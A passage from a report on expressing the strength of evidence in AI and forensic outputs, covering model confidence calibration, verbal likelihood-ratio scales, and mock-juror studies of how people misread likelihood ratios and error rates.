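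The argument leads to three standards beyond calibration. The first is sensitivity to defeaters, facts that undermine a claim. If a user points out that someone has altered the speed of a recording, the model should lower its confidence in a voice identification. The second is a link between reasons and confidence, so a model that describes half of a word as inaudible should not then report 95% confidence. The third is coherence across modalities, meaning the written report must fit the image or sound.

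The paper illustrates the argument with a small test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 30 image-classification items. The test used noise, partly covered images, challenges in text, and "empty pressure" (pushback without a reason). The model gave specific reasons based on what was in the image, but when images were mildly damaged, its stated confidence stayed near the maximum even as the evidence it cited weakened.

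Thirty items are enough to show that this can happen, but too few to estimate how often. If a model failed on 15 of 30 items, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from a third to two-thirds. Three more mistakes would lower measured accuracy by ten percentage points. This matters because high confidence under mild damage is a fault only if accuracy has fallen. The test also covered only one model and one kind of task.

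The argument does not depend on that test, and work on text gives it some support. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had four language models answer questions and report their confidence, then decide whether to give each answer to a user or withhold it. Reported confidence was more closely related to that decision than to whether the answer was right, so it behaved more like a sign of the model's commitment to its answer than an estimate of accuracy.

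### The case for calibration

A decision maker still needs to know how often the model is right when it states a given level of confidence. Suppose an investigator receives 100 transcripts, each marked "95% sure" and each with a persuasive explanation. If only 60 are right, an investigator who acts on all of them will make 40 mistakes. Testing the model on recordings with known answers can reveal that error rate, which the explanations don't show.

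A statement can be measured even if we call it testimony. Basu and colleagues scored the testimony of human listeners with the same formula they used for software. Developers can also measure a model's statements and then correct them. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), relabelling the confidence that text models stated on questions with known answers cut the calibration error from 16–27 percentage points to about 3 points or less.

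Another weakness of judging a model by its reasons is that the model can invent them. Pramono and colleagues examined about 100 made-up answers from each of six models and found that 87% to 99% of them, depending on the model, described things that were not in the video. Such a model would do well on a test that rewarded specific, perceptual reasons, so reasons are useful only if someone checks them against the recording.

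The testimony argument is stronger when applied to a single case. Calibration describes a whole group of answers, and a model that is right on 90% of them may still give an absurd reason for the one that matters. An investigator who is told only "90%" has nothing to check, but if the model writes that the word 14 seconds into the call begins with a clear "s", the investigator can replay that moment.

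It is also worth testing whether a model responds to defeaters (reasons to doubt its evidence), because a model may be well calibrated on ordinary recordings and still ignore a warning that a particular recording is corrupt. This means counting how often its confidence falls after a genuine defeater and how often it falls after an empty objection. Since calibration is also measured by counting, the two approaches are less opposed than the phrase "category error" suggests. A developer can measure whether a model meets the standards for testimony and still base any percentage shown to the user on calibration.

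### Ways to improve stated confidence

The easiest method is to change the prompt. Researchers have tried allowing the model to answer "I don't know" and asking about the image separately. Xuan and colleagues had Qwen2.5-VL describe the image and rate its confidence in that description, then solve the problem and give a final confidence that took the first rating into account. The larger model's calibration error fell from 43.1 to 36.5 percentage points, but its accuracy also rose by 3.3 points, which could explain half of the improvement. Only asking for the confidence in a second turn reduced the error to 40.2 points. A model with a calibration error of 36.5 points should not be used to give investigators confidence percentages.

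Correcting the figures afterwards works better for calibration. Dang and colleagues combined token probabilities, stated confidence and the agreement between the two in a logistic regression fitted to questions with known answers. For GPT-4o on the reasoning test MMStar, this gave a calibration error of 7.7 points, compared with 21.7 for the better of the two original measures. But the AUROC, which measures how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones, was 0.73, slightly below the 0.74 for token probabilities alone.

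Huo and colleagues got a similar result with Whisper. They trained a small program to find tokens whose confidence was probably too high and reduce that confidence. In heavy noise, calibration error fell from 8.6 to 3.6 points, while the ability to separate right tokens from wrong ones barely changed.

Training can teach a model to lower its confidence when an image is damaged. Du, Wang and colleagues, in *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs*, found that a model's confidence stayed almost level as they added noise to the important parts of an image. They then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on pairs of clean and noisy images, rewarding higher confidence on the clean image than on the noisy one, and high confidence in right answers but not in wrong ones. This training and a method that combines several attempts at each question together raised accuracy by 8.8% across four benchmarks.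 But Du and colleagues calculated confidence from token probabilities, so their results do not show whether the training would improve the confidence percentages a model writes.

*AnchorPrompt* (2026) describes a trained prompt, a set of learned numbers that the developer adds to the model's input. With it, three audio-language models answered at most 6.7% of questions when the audio was completely masked and at most 13.4% under extreme noise. They declined fewer than 0.3% of questions about clean recordings. An ordinary written instruction also made one of the models answer less often, but it raised that model's refusals on clean audio to as much as 33.4%. The trained prompt had an advantage in this test because its training included the same two kinds of damage. An investigator's recording is more likely to be somewhere between clean and unusable.

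A system can also estimate a transcript's reliability without relying on the model's own statement. Javadi and colleagues trained a small classifier on the output of Qwen2-Audio's encoder, before the language model writes anything. It sorts recordings into four classes according to how many words the model is likely to get wrong. It put 83% of test recordings in the right class, compared with about 70% for methods based on token probabilities, and 80% when the speakers and kinds of noise were new. The researchers designed it for voice assistants, which can ask a user to repeat an unclear request. An investigator with a recorded call can't ask the speaker to repeat anything, but could still see a warning next to the transcript.

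## Choosing between words and numbers

If testing produces a likelihood ratio of 30, a report can express it as "30 times more probable", as "moderate support", or as both. Forensic scientists disagree about which is best, and anyone who writes the wording an AI system shows its users has to make the same choice.

### The European scale and its rivals

A verbal scale is an ordered list of phrases, each tied to a range of likelihood ratios. The *ENFSI Guideline for Evaluative Reporting in Forensic Science* (2015), from the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes, gives an example with two wordings for each range:

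| Likelihood ratio | Support for the first proposition over the alternative | How probable the findings are if the first proposition is true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No support either way | No assistance with the issue |
| 2 to 10 | Weak support | Slightly more probable |
| 10 to 100 | Moderate support | More probable |
| 100 to 1,000 | Moderately strong support | Appreciably more probable |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Strong support | Much more probable |
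| 10,000 to 1,000,000 | Very strong support | Far more probable |
| Over 1,000,000 | Extremely strong support | Exceedingly more probable |

ENFSI wants experts to work out the likelihood ratio first and only then look up the matching phrase. An expert who starts with the phrase may never ask how probable the findings would be if the alternative were true. In *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?*, most examiners chose "strong support" for a pair of faces whose likelihood ratio the researchers calculated as about 27. On the European table, 27 is "moderate" and "strong" starts at 1,000.

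The boundaries are conventions, so a ratio of 999 is "moderately strong" and one of 1,001 is "strong", though they are practically the same. A single phrase can also cover very different evidence, as "moderate support" did in *R v T*. "Very strong support" covers an even wider range of ratios, from 10,000 to a million.

Other organisations have drawn the lines elsewhere. Marquis, Biedermann and colleagues (2016), in *Discussion on how to implement a verbal scale in a forensic laboratory*, describe the scale they developed at the University of Lausanne. An American working group on DNA analysis published its own in guidelines by SWGDAM (2025), and the regulator for England and Wales did so in the Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026). The same ratio gets a different description from each:

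| Ratio | ENFSI | Marquis and colleagues | SWGDAM | Forensic Science Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Weak support | Weak or limited support | Limited support | Slightly more probable |
| 30 | Moderate support | Moderate support | Limited support | More probable |
| 500 | Moderately strong support | Strong support | Moderate support | Much more probable |
| 5,000 | Strong support | Very strong support | Moderate support | Very much more probable |
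| 20,000 | Very strong support | Extremely strong support | Strong support | Above the top of the scale |

"Much more probable" means a likelihood ratio in the hundreds on the English regulator's scale and in the thousands on ENFSI's, so a lawyer who has learned one scale will misread the other by a factor of ten. SWGDAM at least had some evidence for its boundaries, which it chose partly because misleading results, such as a ratio above 1 for someone whose DNA is not in the sample, mostly fall in the "limited" range and should hardly ever reach the top one.

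Marquis and colleagues argue that no scale is better than another, as long as a laboratory uses the same one for every kind of evidence. A language model's training text probably contains several of these scales, so a developer who wants "strong support" to have one meaning should have ordinary software look up the phrase instead of letting the model choose it.

### Two kinds of phrase

The two wordings in the European table differ in meaning. "The findings are much more probable if the suspect spoke than if someone else did" has the form of a likelihood ratio, with "much" in place of a number. "The findings strongly support the proposition that the suspect spoke" doesn't mention the probability of the findings, so Morrison, Bali and colleagues (2025) argue in *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?* that a statement of support does not really express a likelihood ratio. Some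 scales also name only one proposition, so the reader can't tell what the expert compared it with.

Marquis and colleagues trace verbal scales in forensic science to a 1987 proposal by the statistician Ian Evett, who thought that describing how strongly evidence supports a proposition would stop experts from declaring how probable the proposition was. It may do so, but readers can still take "strongly supports" to mean "highly probable". A phrase in the form of a ratio makes that mistake easier to spot, because the writer has to state what is more probable and under which conditions. It is not known whether readers understand such phrases better. Morrison and colleagues found 17 papers on how people understand numerical likelihood ratios and the alternatives to them, and none had tested a phrase of this kind.

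The European version uses "more probable" for ratios of 10 to 100, even though the phrase is literally true of every ratio above 1.

### The case for words and the case for numbers

Words suit experts who have little data. Marquis and colleagues report that some scientists will give a number only if they can trace it to a calculation, and that a number based on experience can give an illusion of mathematical precision. The Forensic Science Regulator worries that jurors could be misled in the same way. Words are also familiar, and people generally prefer them when facing uncertainty.

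Concern about false precision is a good reason to round a number but a weaker reason to leave it out, since "about 30" or "tens of times" does not look precise. A verbal phrase also does not show how little the expert knows, because "moderate support" reads the same whether it rests on a thousand recordings or a hunch.

Readers can combine numbers. Suppose two independent findings each give "moderate support". If both likelihood ratios are 12, they multiply to 144, which is "moderately strong" support, but if both are 90, they multiply to 8,100, which is "strong". A reader given only the words can't tell which applies. Numbers can also be scored against the truth, using measures such as Cllr, and having to give a number makes an expert think harder about where it comes from.

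A tester can also put a value on a phrase, but only by counting how often a system uses it for same-speaker pairs and for different-speaker pairs. The ratio of those two rates is the phrase's actual value, even if the scale assigns it a different one.

Marquis and colleagues list several ways phrases mislead. Readers expect some kinds of evidence to be stronger than others, so they may take "strong" to mean strong for glass or strong for DNA, although a ratio of 1,000 means the same for both. A label such as "weak" can also make useful evidence sound worthless. In their example, a handwriting expert finds the features of a signature ten times more probable if an unknown person signed the document than if Mr Jones did. If the prior probability that an unknown person signed was 50%, this evidence raises it to about 91%, which could matter a great deal.

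Marquis and colleagues therefore recommend never using a phrase alone. An expert should first say which proposition the findings support and over which alternative, and then, in a separate sentence, how strongly. This is meant to prevent the weak-evidence effect, in which readers take weak support for a proposition as evidence against it. They also suggest a table showing how the likelihood ratio changes several prior odds, and a note on what the result does not mean. They would drop the phrases altogether if people understood likelihood ratios as well as they understand kilograms.

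### What the rules require

Official guidance differs on when words can replace numbers. SWGDAM forbids using its phrases without a number beside them. *Current state*, a review of how experts assess DNA transfer, notes that ENFSI also requires experts to assign a number, while guidance in Britain and Australia allows a purely qualitative assessment in some circumstances.

The Forensic Science Regulator bases the form of the report on how much relevant data the expert has. An expert with enough data should report the likelihood ratio, to two significant figures if it is 10 or more. An expert with limited data should give an order of magnitude, such as "between ten and one hundred times", along with a phrase from a verbal scale. An expert relying on experience alone should use a phrase from that scale and say that other experts may well differ. In this last case, the regulator forbids anyone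 to convert the phrase into a ratio.

This rule is a sensible warning, but it leaves the reader unsure how strong the finding is. "Much more probable" means hundreds of times more probable in one report and has no numerical meaning in another. A juror who has to weigh the finding against an alibi needs some idea of its strength, and will probably guess if the report doesn't give one.

The international standard does not settle whether to use words or numbers. ISO's *Forensic sciences* (2025), Part 4 of ISO 21043, covers interpreting evidence in every forensic discipline, whether an opinion comes directly from human judgement or from a statistical model. Its contents list has separate clauses for quantitative, qualitative and categorical opinions. Its example scales are in an informative annex, so laboratories do not have to adopt them. The Forensic Science Regulator calls its own guidance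 broadly compatible with the standard but uses different terms in its scale.

ISO 21043 is stricter about what an opinion can cover. Charles Berger, who helped write it, told the University of Twente that it "limits what experts can say. For good reasons." His example was a handwriting comparison, which cannot by itself show how probable it is that a particular person wrote the text.

### Printing the whole scale

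SWGDAM and the Forensic Science Regulator both say that a report using a phrase from a verbal scale should also print the rest of the scale, because a reader who sees "moderate support" needs to know what lies above and below it. Berger and Stoel (2018), in *Response to "a study of the perception of verbal expressions of the strength of evidence"*, add that the scale must define each phrase in numbers. They were replying to an experiment in which people rated phrases on a 20-point scale without being told what the phrases were supposed to mean. They argue that such an experiment can't show that a verbal scale fails, because the scale needs its definitions to work.

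Marquis and colleagues oppose printing the scale beside a number because a reader who sees a ratio near the bottom may dismiss it as a poor result, when only its effect on the odds in this case matters. They also cite a Dutch study in which lawyers disagreed about what the phrases meant even with the whole scale in front of them.

The objection is fair, but it applies to any ranked vocabulary, and "weak" suggests a low rank even without the list. The Dutch result is stronger evidence that readers may not use a definition given elsewhere on the page. Experiments outside forensic science, described below, found the same thing.

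### How people rank the phrases

In *Perception problems of the verbal scale*, Mullen and colleagues (2014) gave 400 volunteers extracts from expert witness statements and asked how strong the evidence sounded. They called their results preliminary but concluded that lay people seriously misunderstood the terms and that the scale did not achieve its purpose. Berger and Stoel's objection applies to studies like this if the volunteers had no definitions of the terms, but jurors and investigators often have none either.

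In *Calibrating the perceived strength of evidence of forensic testimony statements*, Busey and Klutzke (2022) compared phrases with numbers directly. They recruited 126 fingerprint examiners and 188 members of the American public. Participants watched an eight-minute video, put the statements from each of six scales in order, and then dragged all 20 statements onto one vertical line. The top of the line meant the most support imaginable for the prints coming from the same finger, and the bottom meant the most for different fingers. The researchers excluded 62 people, mostly for placing statements in an impossible order.

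Both groups rated "Identification" as stronger evidence than a random match probability of 1 in 100,000, which is the chance that a print from someone else would match. But studies of examiners' errors have found about one false identification in 1,000, so Busey and Klutzke estimate that an identification is worth a ratio of roughly 1,000. By that estimate, people gave more weight to the weaker statement. An expert who replaces a flat conclusion with an honest number may therefore seem to have weaker evidence.

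The public also saw no clear difference between "Identification" and "Extremely strong support for common source", while examiners placed "Identification" much higher. American fingerprint examiners were considering the second phrase as a more cautious replacement for the first, but it may not sound more cautious to the public.

Some numbers confused people. One statement meant that the similarity between two prints was greater than in 98% of same-source pairs and in less than 0.1% of different-source pairs. Participants tended to place it at 98 on the line, and a similar statement with 50% and 1% at 50, as if they had ignored the second figure. About a third of the participants recruited online put at least one random match probability in the wrong order, despite having just sorted them correctly. The study is evidence against these numerical formats, but it did not include a plain "1,000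 times more probable". It also measured only how strong each statement sounded, and an earlier study found that people treated strong numerical statements and categorical ones alike.

Experts still use categorical and vague wording. *Auditing the logical sufficiency of expert evidence* examined the reports and testimony in one Australian case and found that every expert gave at least one categorical conclusion. The phonetics expert used the word "apparently". Only a biologist put a number on the strength of the evidence.

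### Probability words in climate and intelligence reports

Climate scientists and intelligence analysts have a similar problem with words such as "likely". These words describe the probability that something is true or will happen, which is a posterior probability, not a likelihood ratio. But more people have studied how readers interpret these words.

A 1951 intelligence estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, wrote in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant, their figures ranged from 20% to 80%.

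Organisations responded by defining their terms, but their definitions differ. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses "likely" to mean a probability of at least 66%, while in the American intelligence standard it means 55% to 80%.

Defining probability terms does little on its own to make readers interpret them as intended. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, tested the IPCC's terms in 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers consistently took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Putting the numerical range next to each term brought readers closer to the intended meaning and helped them tell the terms apart.

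Readers are more likely to interpret a probability term as intended when its numerical range appears in the same sentence. In *Verbal probabilities: Very likely to be somewhat more confusing than numbers*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) had 924 people read statements using the American intelligence terms. Some saw the range in brackets in the sentence, some could click to open a table, some could hover over the word to see its range, and the rest had no help. Agreement with the official meanings averaged 66% with brackets and 32% with no help. Neither the table nor the hover text made a substantial difference. If a developer puts the meaning of "moderate support" behind an information icon, most users are unlikely to learn it.

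### What language models mean by "likely"

A language model can both write probability words for people and read the ones that people write. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, gave ten models statements in which a speaker expressed a degree of certainty, and asked how probable the speaker thought the claim was. Seven of the models turned the words into numbers much as people do. But their answers depended more than people's did on whether the claim was true, even though the question was only about what the speaker believed.

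Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2026) found in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 interpreted some English probability words as people do and others differently. The models' interpretations also shifted when the prompts were in Chinese or mentioned a person's gender. These models are several generations old, and newer ones may be closer to human usage, so a developer would have to test the current model in the languages its users speak.

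The results matter most when one system's report passes through another. Suppose an audio model writes that a caller "probably" said "site", and a second model summarises the case file for an investigator. If the second model rates "site" as implausible, it may interpret "probably" as a lower probability than the first model used it to express. If the first model had reported 70% instead, a change would be easier to notice.

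### One finding in four formats

A hypothetical prison phone system issues an alert after comparing the caller's voice with the voices of the PIN owner and other prisoners. The likelihood ratio is 30 in favour of another prisoner. Repeating the calculation with different samples of the test recordings gives ratios from 10 to 90.

| Format | What the investigator reads |
|---|---|
| Number | "This voice is about 30 times more probable if another prisoner made the call than if the PIN's owner did." |
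| Phrase | "The recording gives moderate support for another prisoner having made the call, rather than the PIN's owner." |
| Both | "This voice is about 30 times more probable if another prisoner made the call than if the PIN's owner did (moderate support)." |
| Range | "This voice is between 10 and 90 times more probable if another prisoner made the call than if the PIN's owner did." |

The phrase is the easiest to read but the least useful, because the investigator can't combine it with anything and may have learned a different scale. The number avoids both problems but doesn't show how much it depends on the test. With the prior odds of 1 to 100 from the island example, a ratio of 30 gives a probability of 23%, and the ends of the range give 9% and 47%. In all three cases the PIN's owner is still the more probable caller, which an investigator might not guess from "moderate support".

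A range needs an explanation of what it covers. The University of Dundee's *Communicating uncertainty* gives an example in which fibres provide 50 times more support for one location than another, then rewrites the figure as "between 10 to 100 times". That range could be a band from a verbal scale or a margin of error, which mean different things. SWGDAM lets laboratories report a single estimate, a lower limit or both ends of an interval, but requires them to disclose which they used.

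SWGDAM also suggests a way to make a number more concrete. If the ratios are well calibrated, at most one in 30 calls made by the PIN's owner would produce a ratio of 30 or more in favor of someone else having made the call. A developer can check this rate against test recordings. The investigator still needs to know how common PIN sharing is.

The combined format is best for most AI reports, with the range added when its two ends would lead to different decisions. The number should appear in the sentence itself, and the phrase should come from a fixed table. If the developer has no tested ratio, a phrase alone is a poor substitute. The English regulator accepts a phrase alone from a human expert whose experience a court can question, but software has no such experience, and its developer could have tested it.

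## How jurors misread the strength of evidence

A developer can test a likelihood ratio carefully and state it in a clear sentence, and the reader may still give it the wrong weight. Psychologists study this with mock jurors. They ask how probable each juror thinks a proposition is, present the expert's evidence, and ask again. Writing both answers as odds and dividing the second by the first gives the effective likelihood ratio:

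effective likelihood ratio = posterior odds ÷ prior odds

Suppose a juror thinks there is a 20% probability that the suspect made a threatening call. An expert says the voice evidence is 3,000 times more probable if the suspect made the call than if someone else did, and the juror moves to 60%. The juror's odds have risen from 0.25 to 1.5, which is a factor of 6 instead of 3,000. Applying the full 3,000 would have raised the odds to 750 to 1, or a probability of about 99.9%.

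### Large numbers with small effects

In their 2025 review of 17 papers, Morrison and colleagues found nine that compared jurors' effective ratios with the ratios experts stated. With one possible exception, the average juror used a weaker ratio than the expert had stated, and usually a much weaker one. When the expert stated a ratio of a million, the median effective ratio was often less than ten, though individual jurors varied widely.

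Some of the gap comes from the way researchers ask the question. Jurors who must answer in whole percentages from 1 to 99 can't show an effective ratio above 9,801, and a juror who starts at 20% can't show one above 396. Thompson and Newman (2015), in *Lay understanding of forensic statistics*, asked some of their 541 participants to write down odds and others to tick a line on a list that ran from "impossible" to "certain", mostly in steps of ten. With the list, the answers about DNA evidence came much closer to what Bayes' rule requires. Morrison and colleagues are not convinced that the participants who used the list understood the evidence any better. Those participants may have picked a position near the top without paying much attention to the number.

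The limits of a percentage scale also can't explain the results for small ratios. When Nance and Morris (2002) gave people a ratio of 25, the median effective ratio was between 4.5 and 9. In an experiment by Bali and colleagues (2021), the median effective ratio was less than 10 for a stated ratio of 100. It made no clear difference whether people saw the ratio itself, a 1 in 100 chance that a random person would match, or a phrase from a verbal scale.

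Jurors usually give more weight to a larger ratio than to a smaller one. But nearly all the experiments on this used only two ratios, one low and one high. In those that used more, some large increases in the ratio made little or no difference. Martire and colleagues (2013) found that a ratio of 450 moved people more than 4.5 did, but that 495,000 moved them no more than 450. *Diagnostic information produces better calibrated judgments about forensic comparison evidence* (Ribeiro, McKimmie and Tangen, 2022) reports an experiment with five ratios. People responded about equally to 5 and 55. They responded more strongly to 550, 5,500 and 550,000, but about equally to those three.

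Morrison and colleagues suggest that people may have just two responses to a likelihood ratio, a low one and a high one, and switch between them somewhere between 100 and 450. This is still a hypothesis, because they inferred it by comparing experiments that differed in many other ways. If it is right, people would respond the same way to a ratio of 5 as to a ratio of 55. From even odds, a ratio of 5 gives a probability of 83% and a ratio of 55 gives 98%, a big difference to someone deciding whether to act.

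Several attempts to help have made little difference. Nance and Morris gave some people a chart showing what each starting probability should become. Their median effective ratio for a stated ratio of 25 was between 4.1 and 5.4, no better than without the chart. The possible exception in the review is a 2016 experiment by Bayer and colleagues. People in it who also saw a full verbal scale had a median effective ratio of about the right size. However, participants gave their first and second answers on scales that did not match, and Morrison and colleagues could not work out how the experimenters had calculated the ratios.

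### When weak support counts against a proposition

When evidence is very weak, some people treat it as supporting the opposite side. How often this weak-evidence effect occurs depends heavily on the format. Martire and colleagues (2014) told some mock jurors that the evidence gave "weak or limited" support to the prosecution's proposition and gave others the corresponding number. According to Morrison and colleagues, 64% of those who saw only the phrase treated the evidence as counting against that proposition, compared with 32% of those who also saw the whole verbal scale with its numerical ranges and 13% of those who saw a number. A fourth group saw a cross just to the right of the middle of an unnumbered line, and 38% of them made the mistake.

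A juror who hears "weak support" and lowers their belief in the prosecution's case from 50% to 40%, when it should rise to 83%, is treating useful evidence for the prosecution as evidence for the defence. Printing the scale helps, which supports the policy of the bodies that require it, but about a third of readers still misread the evidence.

In the same team's 2013 experiment, the effect was not symmetrical. "Weak or limited" support for the defence's proposition did not push the typical juror towards guilt. One possible explanation is that jurors expect a prosecution expert to bring strong evidence, and so take "weak" as an admission that the case has failed. Inattention probably also explains some of the errors, at least in online experiments. A few people shift their view in the wrong direction with every format, including plain numbers.

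### Explaining the ratio

Most of these experiments presented a likelihood ratio in writing without explaining what it meant. In many countries, though, an expert testifies aloud and can explain it. *Does explaining the meaning of likelihood ratios improve lay understanding?* (Thompson, Grady and Morrison, 2025) tested whether an explanation helps, using voice evidence.

Their participants watched a video of an expert who gave a likelihood ratio of either 30 or 3,000. The researchers varied the rest of the case so that some participants would start with higher prior odds than others. For some participants, the expert explained what a likelihood ratio is and how to use one to update the odds. Before and after the testimony, participants said whether the speaker was more likely to be the suspect, more likely to be someone else, or equally likely to be either. Those who chose one side picked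 a range for how much more likely it was, and then gave an exact number.

The ratio of 3,000 had more effect than the ratio of 30, but most people gave either one less weight than its stated value. Of the 232 people who heard the explanation, 7 (3%) updated their odds by the stated ratio, compared with 2 of the 272 who did not hear it (0.7%). Those counts leave out anyone who started at even odds and ended at the expert's number, because the prosecutor's fallacy would have given the same answer.

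The explanation did not clearly reduce the prosecutor's fallacy either. With the same exclusion, 31 of the 232 people who heard it (13%) gave posterior odds equal to the stated ratio, compared with 47 of the 272 who did not hear it (17%). Chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

Thompson and colleagues point out two weaknesses in their explanation. It used a ratio of 4 in an example instead of the ratio in the case, so people had to apply the method to a new number. Its first example also began from even odds, so it may have taught some people the fallacy. A better explanation might work. But even if the whole difference between 0.7% and 3% was real, about 97% of the people who heard this one did not update correctly.

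### How common the prosecutor's fallacy is

Other experiments have put the rate of the prosecutor's fallacy anywhere from 2% to 93%, largely because they set people different tasks. Nance and Morris, like Thompson and colleagues, asked people for their own estimates and looked for answers that the fallacy would produce. Taroni and Aitken (1998), Thompson and Newman, and Bali and colleagues (2021) showed people a statement containing the fallacy and asked whether it was correct:

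| Experiment | Task | Share who committed or accepted the fallacy |
|---|---|---|
| Nance and Morris | Estimate the probability of guilt | 2% to 9%, depending on the format |
| Thompson and colleagues | Give odds before and after the testimony | 13% with an explanation, 17% without |
| Taroni and Aitken | Judge excerpts from real trials | 15% of criminal-justice professionals, 32% of forensic-science students, 69% of forensic-medicine students |
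| Thompson and Newman | Judge two written interpretations | 86% after seeing a likelihood ratio, 26% after seeing a phrase |
| Bali and colleagues (2021) | Judge one written interpretation | 93% after seeing a likelihood ratio, 84% after seeing a phrase |

People rarely produce the fallacy themselves, but they often accept it when someone else states it. Morrison and colleagues suspect that many participants agreed with a statement because it resembled the testimony they had just read. In Thompson and Newman's experiment, people tended to accept the version of the fallacy that matched the testimony they had read, "100 times more likely" after "100 times more likely" and "one chance in 100" after "1 in 100". The phrases appeared much less likely to lead people into the fallacy in that experiment, perhaps only because neither false statement resembled them. In Bali and colleagues' experiment,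 that advantage almost disappeared.

The lower rates are also uncertain. Nance and Morris counted an answer of 96% as a sign of the fallacy, because reading a ratio of 25 as odds gives 25 ÷ 26, or 96%. But a juror who started at even odds and correctly multiplied them by 25 would also arrive at 96%.

Two studies by van Straalen and colleagues, published in 2020 and 2023, show how easily researchers can mistake a sensible answer for an error. Readers saw a likelihood ratio of 5 million, then a statement that there was "more than a 50% chance" that the fingermark was the suspect's. Between 40% and 42% called the statement correct, which the 2020 paper treated as the prosecutor's fallacy. But after seeing that ratio, anyone who had thought there was even a one in a million chance that the suspect left the mark should have agreed with the statement, so it is more surprising that most readers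 did not.

### Good reasons to discount the number

Jurors who give a ratio of 3,000 much less weight than its stated value may understand it but doubt the expert or the laboratory. Ribeiro and colleagues describe the case of Adam Scott, whom British police charged with a rape in Manchester in 2011 after a private laboratory matched his DNA to a sample from the victim. Scott's phone records placed him in Plymouth, more than 300 kilometres away. He had spent five months in prison awaiting trial when an investigation found that laboratory staff had contaminated the sample with his DNA. A calculation of how rare his DNA profile was would not have included the possibility of contamination.

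Allowing for such mistakes changes large ratios far more than small ones. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a mix-up would make an innocent suspect appear to match, and that the evidence would certainly point to the suspect if he were guilty. The ratio a juror should use is then:

adjusted ratio = 1 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 ÷ stated ratio)

| Stated ratio | Adjusted ratio |
|---|---|
| 5 | 4.8 |
| 55 | 36 |
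| 550 | 85 |
| 5,500 | 98 |
| 550,000 | 100 |

This doubt would justify treating 550 and 550,000 almost alike, as Ribeiro and colleagues' participants did, but not treating 5 and 55 alike. It can therefore explain only the upper half of the pattern. Reducing a million to less than ten also takes a great deal of doubt, because the juror would have to believe that the evidence had more than a 10% chance of incriminating an innocent person.

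Thompson and Newman tested whether people's doubts were large enough to explain their answers. They asked each participant how likely it was that an innocent person would be incriminated by coincidence, by a laboratory error or by someone planting evidence. From those estimates they calculated how much the evidence should have changed the participant's belief in guilt. People gave DNA evidence about as much weight as their estimates implied, but they gave shoeprint evidence too little. In an earlier experiment, Thompson, Kaasa and Peterson (2013) found that jurors gave DNA evidence too much weight when the risk of laboratory error was high.

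The shoeprint result is good evidence of a mistake, though participants may have had doubts that the three questions did not cover, such as whether comparing shoeprints works at all. Thompson and colleagues found signs of such doubt about voice evidence. Participants who rated the expert's testimony more highly, for example for its credibility or the validity of its methods, tended to use higher effective ratios. Participants who started with higher odds tended to use lower ratios, perhaps because they were reluctant to become almost certain.

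Doubts about voice evidence also appear in verdicts. Garrett, Crozier and Grady (2020), in *Error Rates, Likelihood Ratios, and Jury Evaluation of Forensic Evidence*, surveyed 897 people who read testimony about either a fingerprint or a voice comparison. The case was a shop robbery with one piece of evidence linking the defendant to the crime, according to CSAFE, an American research centre for forensic statistics. The expert either identified the defendant outright or gave a likelihood ratio, and some people also read about error rates. The odds of a guilty vote were about seven times higher with the fingerprint than with the voice. Reading about error rates cut the odds of a guilty vote by about two-thirds for fingerprints but had no clear effect for voices. Garrett and colleagues conclude that jurors weigh evidence according to what they already believe about its reliability. People who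 already distrust voice comparison may learn little from hearing that it can go wrong.

Some of the apparent underweighting comes from studies asking the wrong question. Seven of the 17 papers in the review gave people evidence about where a trace came from and then asked about guilt. A juror can be nearly certain that the defendant's shoe left a print and still think the defendant had an innocent reason to be there.

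Morrison and colleagues recommend a better experiment, which would ask people after the testimony what odds they now believe and what the odds would be if they completely accepted the expert's ratio. The second answer would show whether people can use the ratio, and the difference between the two answers would show how much they distrust it.

### Giving error rates instead

If jurors worry about mistakes, an expert could tell them how often mistakes happen. Ribeiro and colleagues compared this approach with likelihood ratios in a murder case involving a fingerprint. Some of the 738 participants read one of the five ratios mentioned above. The others read that the examiner had declared a match, and that examiners in a test had been right 50%, 63%, 75%, 88% or 99% of the time. Participants' estimates of the probability that the print was the defendant's rose much more steeply with accuracy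 than with the likelihood ratio.

A second experiment, with 499 people, combined the two formats. People who saw only a ratio of 5.5 million put the probability that the print was the defendant's at 84% on average. The average was 66% when people also read that examiners were right 63% of the time. Adding the ratio to an accuracy figure made no significant difference. This is sensible, because a one-in-millions chance of a coincidental match hardly matters if examiners are wrong more than a third of the time.

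Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that experts should strongly consider reporting accuracy and error rates, but their first experiment supports this less well than it seems to. If errors are equally common for matching and non-matching prints, a match has a likelihood ratio of 1 when the examiner is right 50% of the time and 99 when the examiner is right 99% of the time. Starting from even odds, someone who interpreted the evidence perfectly would therefore go from 50% to 99% across the five accuracy levels, but only from 83% to almost 100% across the five likelihood ratios. Much of the steeper rise with accuracy may come from the values the researchers chose, and they accept that the two sets were not equivalent.

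People may also have copied the accuracy figure. In the second experiment, those who read only that examiners were right 63% of the time gave an average probability of 63%. That is correct if the odds were even before the examiner's report, but far too high if the print could have come from any of a hundred people.

How an expert presents an error rate seems to matter. Ribeiro and colleagues contrast their results with a 1995 experiment by Koehler and colleagues, in which a laboratory error rate had no effect on verdicts. Those jurors read only a brief statement that the chance of human error was about 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 50. Ribeiro's participants read how many of 100 matching pairs and 100 non-matching pairs examiners got wrong in a test.

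An overall error rate also treats strong and weak matches alike, as declaring a match does. It is better suited to software that only raises an alert.

### Hearing the voices as well as the expert

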